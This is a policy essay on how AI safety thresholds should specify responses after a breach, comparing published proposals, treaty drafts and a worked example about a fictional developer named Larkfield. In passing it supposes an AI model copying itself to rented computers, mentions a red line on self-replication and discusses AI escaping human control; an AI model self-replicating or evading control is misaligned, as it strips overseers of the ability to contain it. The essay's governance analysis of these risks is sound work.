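Most AI thresholds specify the safeguards required after a crossing, but not what happens if those safeguards are missing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Companies and governments have written much more about what triggers a pause than about what lifts it or who adjudicates.

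### Published proposals

Organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines still list how to respond to a crossed line as an open research question, with possible measures ranging from taxes to sabotaging the offending project. The EU's Code of Practice lets each company write its own criteria for whether to go ahead with a model.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* recommends lines that are clear, universal and obviously unacceptable to cross. It suggests fines, liability and automatic shutdown after a line is crossed, but gives no amounts or deadlines and names no responsible body. In December 2025, 76 experts discussed red lines at the Athens Roundtable. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they suggested restrictions that would tighten automatically at certain levels of capability, but these levels were "yet to be defined". They also discussed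 letting governments license independent certifiers. A developer that failed certification could then lose its licence to operate.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) concentrates on preventing a breach. It cites a survey in which almost 97% of AI experts thought an immediate halt after a breach was technically feasible, though this doesn't mean they expected one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a way to replace phrases such as "meaningful uplift" with probabilities. A developer would estimate how likely each step of an attack is, given the steps before it, and a high enough overall risk would trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. Experts would have to supply many of the numbers because there is little data.

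The most detailed plan for companies is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It proposes that when a model fails a set of danger tests, its developer should stop training and releasing it and any similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be told and would do the same. All would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. But the plan sets no deadlines, and it does not define how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar.

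Proposals for governments are more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A council, initially the United States and China, could then require more monitoring, make the country give up computing hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb the project, but they would have to announce what would make them stop.

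Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that a new organisation spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing a limit on training. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse.

### The parts of a post-breach clause

None of these proposals is a complete clause. The table lists eight parts that a complete clause seems to need, judging by what went wrong without them. "Published" means someone has proposed the part for AI, and "inference" means only the past failure supports it.

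| Part | Failure it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning level below the line | OpenAI had no written standard for Critical safeguards when Astra approached that level | Published |
| Named body that declares the crossing | Nobody could settle whether AI had crossed the red line on self-replication | Published |
| Automatic first response | Governments attached no consequence to passing 1.5°C | Published |
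| Time limit for missing safeguards | Governments promised to limit overshoot but set no maximum length | Inference |
| Condition for resuming | On a literal reading, OpenAI could end its own halt by writing a standard | Published, but without details |
| Public record against the original line | Anthropic need not report whether its models crossed the thresholds it deleted | Partly published |
| Rule on who may change the line, and when | Anthropic removed a research threshold two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out | Partly published |
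| Next line fixed in advance | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level early | Published |

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a project must report and those that would make it pause. Presumably, the buffer should match the time needed to build the safeguards. If that takes six months, a time-horizon threshold of 32 hours would need a warning level of about ten hours at METR's growth rate. Google DeepMind has promised to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts this as early warning, but the model will already have crossed the threshold by then.

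The clause also has to name who declares a crossing. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action, as they have in climate talks. Governments should decide well beforehand who will act and with what authority. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, one agency would need to take charge and have the legal power to shut those computers down.

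The body that declares crossings needs tests, but it should not rely on them alone. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the further it gets from the actual danger. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise definition may also be untestable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had defined its higher threshold for AI research quite precisely in numbers but had not explained how it would measure them. One solution is to treat a failed test as a crossing unless the body finds otherwise, and to let the body declare a crossing on other evidence too. If the body can't rule out a crossing by a fixed date, the model should count as having crossed the threshold, as it did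 under Anthropic's 2025 rule.

Alaga and Schuett think a pause is so intrusive that only very dangerous results should trigger it. But a high trigger leaves little time to respond, and a burdensome response gives a company a reason not to admit that it has crossed the threshold. A lighter response at a lower threshold is probably better. For a few weeks, the company would lock down the weights, deny outsiders access to the model and stop making it more capable. It could plan in advance what other work to run on the computers this frees up.

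The draft treaty sets deadlines for answering accusations but none for finishing safeguards. A clause could set one and automatically impose a heavier response if the company misses it. Only the outside body should be able to grant an extension, and only once.

The condition for resuming is the hardest part to write. Finke reviewed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. A condition is seldom both accurate and easy to verify. For example, a year without AI incidents is fairly easy to check but proves little about more powerful models, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. Safety tests can also mislead. Finke describes a system that withstood about 3,000 hours of attempts to make it produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several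 people succeeded within five days. A condition for public release should therefore include a public test if the subject is safe enough to test publicly.

Governments can also impose restrictions without a clear way to lift them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, so it was unclear what would resolve them.

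Participants in Athens suggested using cryptographic commitments for the public record. A developer would publish a short code calculated from its threshold and test plan. If it later changed either one, the code would no longer match. The developer could keep dangerous test details secret at first and still prove later that it had not altered them. It would also make sense for the developer to keep publishing results against the old threshold for a fixed period, perhaps two years, after replacing it.

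Under the draft treaty, amendments need the consensus of the governing council, while a technical body can change definitions and methods unless the council vetoes the change. Requiring consensus makes a threshold hard to loosen, but it also lets one member block tightening. The clause could instead allow tightening at any time by a large majority, and forbid loosening from when a model reaches the warning level until the breach is over. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

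*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals with up to three thresholds. Under one proposal, only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that by early 2025 xAI had used more than ten times the higher limit to train Grok 3. Setting the next threshold in advance doesn't ensure that it stays useful, so the outside body should review it each time a model crosses the current one.

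### A worked example

Suppose a company called Larkfield tests how many of 100 well-defended computer systems its models can break into without human help. The warning level is 10 systems, the threshold is 20 and the next threshold is 40. During training, the model's score doubles every 3.6 months.

When a model reaches 20, Larkfield must stop training it and keep outsiders away from it. Once an outside body declares the crossing, Larkfield has 60 days to finish its security for the weights and its filters against misuse. It may resume training and release the model when both have passed independent tests. In 2027, events go as follows:

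- **4 January:** The model breaks into 10 systems, and Larkfield starts work on the safeguards.
- **24 April:** The model breaks into 20 systems, and training stops.
- **1 May:** The outside body declares the crossing.
- **15 June:** The security for the weights passes its test.
- **30 June:** Larkfield misses the deadline because its filters still fail.
- **10 July:** A rival releases a similar model with weak filters.
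- **28 August:** Larkfield's filters pass.

Under a ratchet, the rival's release changes nothing. Larkfield resumes training and releases its model on 28 August, seven weeks after the rival. The outside body may also tighten the rule, for example by lowering the warning level so that Larkfield starts work on its filters earlier next time.

Under a reset, Larkfield can replace the threshold itself. On 15 July it raises the threshold to 25, arguing that similar models are already available. This puts its model below the threshold, so Larkfield resumes training and releases the model to a million people that day. At the same rate of improvement, the version in training passes the new threshold on 19 August, five weeks later.

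An overshoot limit keeps the threshold at 20 but allows a restricted exception. Because the weights are secure, Larkfield may give access to up to 200 vetted security experts for up to 60 days after the missed deadline. They start on 1 July and look for flaws that software makers can fix. Training stays paused, and the public doesn't get access until the filters are in place.

| Result | Ratchet | Reset | Overshoot limit |
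|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | 126 days | 82 days | 126 days |
| Access before the filters pass | Nobody outside | 1 million people for 44 days | 200 experts for 58 days |
| Person-days of access without adequate filters | 0 | 44 million | 11,600 |
| Public release | 28 August | 15 July | 28 August |
| Threshold afterwards | 20, then 40 | 25, already passed | 20, then 40 |

The overshoot limit does best in this example because the experts can begin repairs nine days before the rival's release. The ratchet avoids any risk from Larkfield's model but also keeps the model from defenders. If the filters had taken until October, the experts would have lost access on 29 August. If the security for the weights had been late instead, the overshoot limit would have allowed no outside access and had the same effect as the ratchet.

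A reset could still be right in other circumstances. If the outside body discovered that many of the 100 systems had been badly defended, a score of 20 would show much less ability than everyone had thought. The threshold would then need correcting, and a strict ratchet would prevent that. Larkfield's reset was different because the rival's release was not evidence that Larkfield's model was less dangerous.

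### Matching the line to the harm

Raman and colleagues suggest that a bright line may make sense earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences are often slower and more expensive than software repairs. The same reasoning supports absolute red lines wherever the harm is irreversible and graded thresholds elsewhere, though that rule goes further than their proposal.

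Some of the worst harms are also the hardest to define. The World Economic Forum's contributors acknowledge that whether advice on weapons of mass destruction counts as effective depends on the user's intent and knowledge. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or on how capable it would have to be. A red line around an observable action may work better than one around a capability. For example, a developer could promise never to publish the weights of a model that has reached the warning level for biological weapons. If a developer does plan to publish a model's weights, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the line well below human expert ability, perhaps halfway to it.

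Mengesha and colleagues give another reason for strictness about loss of control. In a pilot study, they assessed which of 13 government capabilities would be indispensable in various AI crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response. Biological scenarios depended on few of them. The ratings are provisional and come from a small team that had planned to assess 65 capabilities. But the ratings suggest that governments should not count on recovering after a model escapes.

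An absolute red line still needs most of the clause, because someone has to declare the violation, contain the system and keep a public record. But the clause should have no overshoot allowance, and no later condition should make the forbidden act acceptable, so the developer can resume only its other work.

Graded thresholds suit cyber capabilities when the developer controls every copy of the model and can limit who uses it. They also suit harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination, where definitions vary between countries and a universal red line would be hard to agree on. A developer could add safeguards as the evidence of harm grew, and a ratchet would stop it from removing them just because they were expensive.

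### Whether planning for a breach invites one

A company that knows it can exceed a threshold for 60 days may plan to use all of them. Geden and Löschel had the same worry about temperature overshoot. Raman and colleagues also prefer policies that prevent intolerable risks over safeguards added after the harm.

An overshoot clause should make a breach unprofitable by keeping the costly part of the response in force and banning any income from the exception. Suppose Larkfield could finish its filters on time by spending another $10 million. If it can earn $20 million from early access while it is late, and being late costs it nothing, it makes more money by missing the deadline. But if the clause bans charging for early access, and the training pause costs $2 million a day, finishing 59 days late costs $118 million, so Larkfield saves money by finishing on time.

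Sharif and Shu's experiments with emergency reserves offer some reassurance that specifying a response to a breach won't encourage one. People with a small allowance they were discouraged from using persisted more than people with a strict goal. But the participants were pursuing step goals and typing tasks, and nobody appears to have tested whether AI companies that specify a response breach their thresholds more often. OpenAI left its response vague and still trained a Critical model.

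The objection is strongest for irreversible harm, where a single planned breach could be one too many.

### Whether any clause can bind a developer in a race

In June 2026, Anthropic advocated a pause, but only if several leading developers in different countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). *Response to Coordinated pausing* notes that developers may worry about falling behind competitors, so they would need a clear reason to pause. Felstead points out that no developer paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter.

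US antitrust law could also prevent companies from pausing together, because it normally treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever their reasons. Felstead explains that the features that make a pause effective, such as notifying rivals, verifying compliance and punishing defectors, also help to prove an illegal agreement. A court might not accept safety as a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Companies that lost such a case could owe plaintiffs three times their losses.

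In one version of Alaga and Schuett's plan, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, but still risky. A law requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold would largely remove the legal risk, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring, but Felstead sees no sign of one soon.

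The objection is therefore right about long pauses that depend on one company's goodwill, but less convincing about short ones. OpenAI held back its largest training run for several weeks in 2026, and Anthropic delayed its newest model by at least six weeks, though no rival had agreed to match either delay. A clause can also make defection visible. Larkfield could still release its model on 15 July under the ratchet, but it would break its own published rule, and California could sue if that rule was part of the company's legal safety framework.

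Governments in a race have a similar choice, and the two treaty proposals disagree about how easily they should be able to leave the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice, because a developer has built a large data centre in about that time, and members may need to respond if a country outside the treaty starts building one. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Even after leaving, it could face military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

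The stricter treaty would be harder to escape, but a government that left to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. The other members would then have to choose between letting it continue and using force, possibly against a nuclear power and on disputed evidence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Without it, a post-breach clause can probably delay a developer for weeks or a few months, so companies need to have most of the safeguards ready before a model reaches the threshold.
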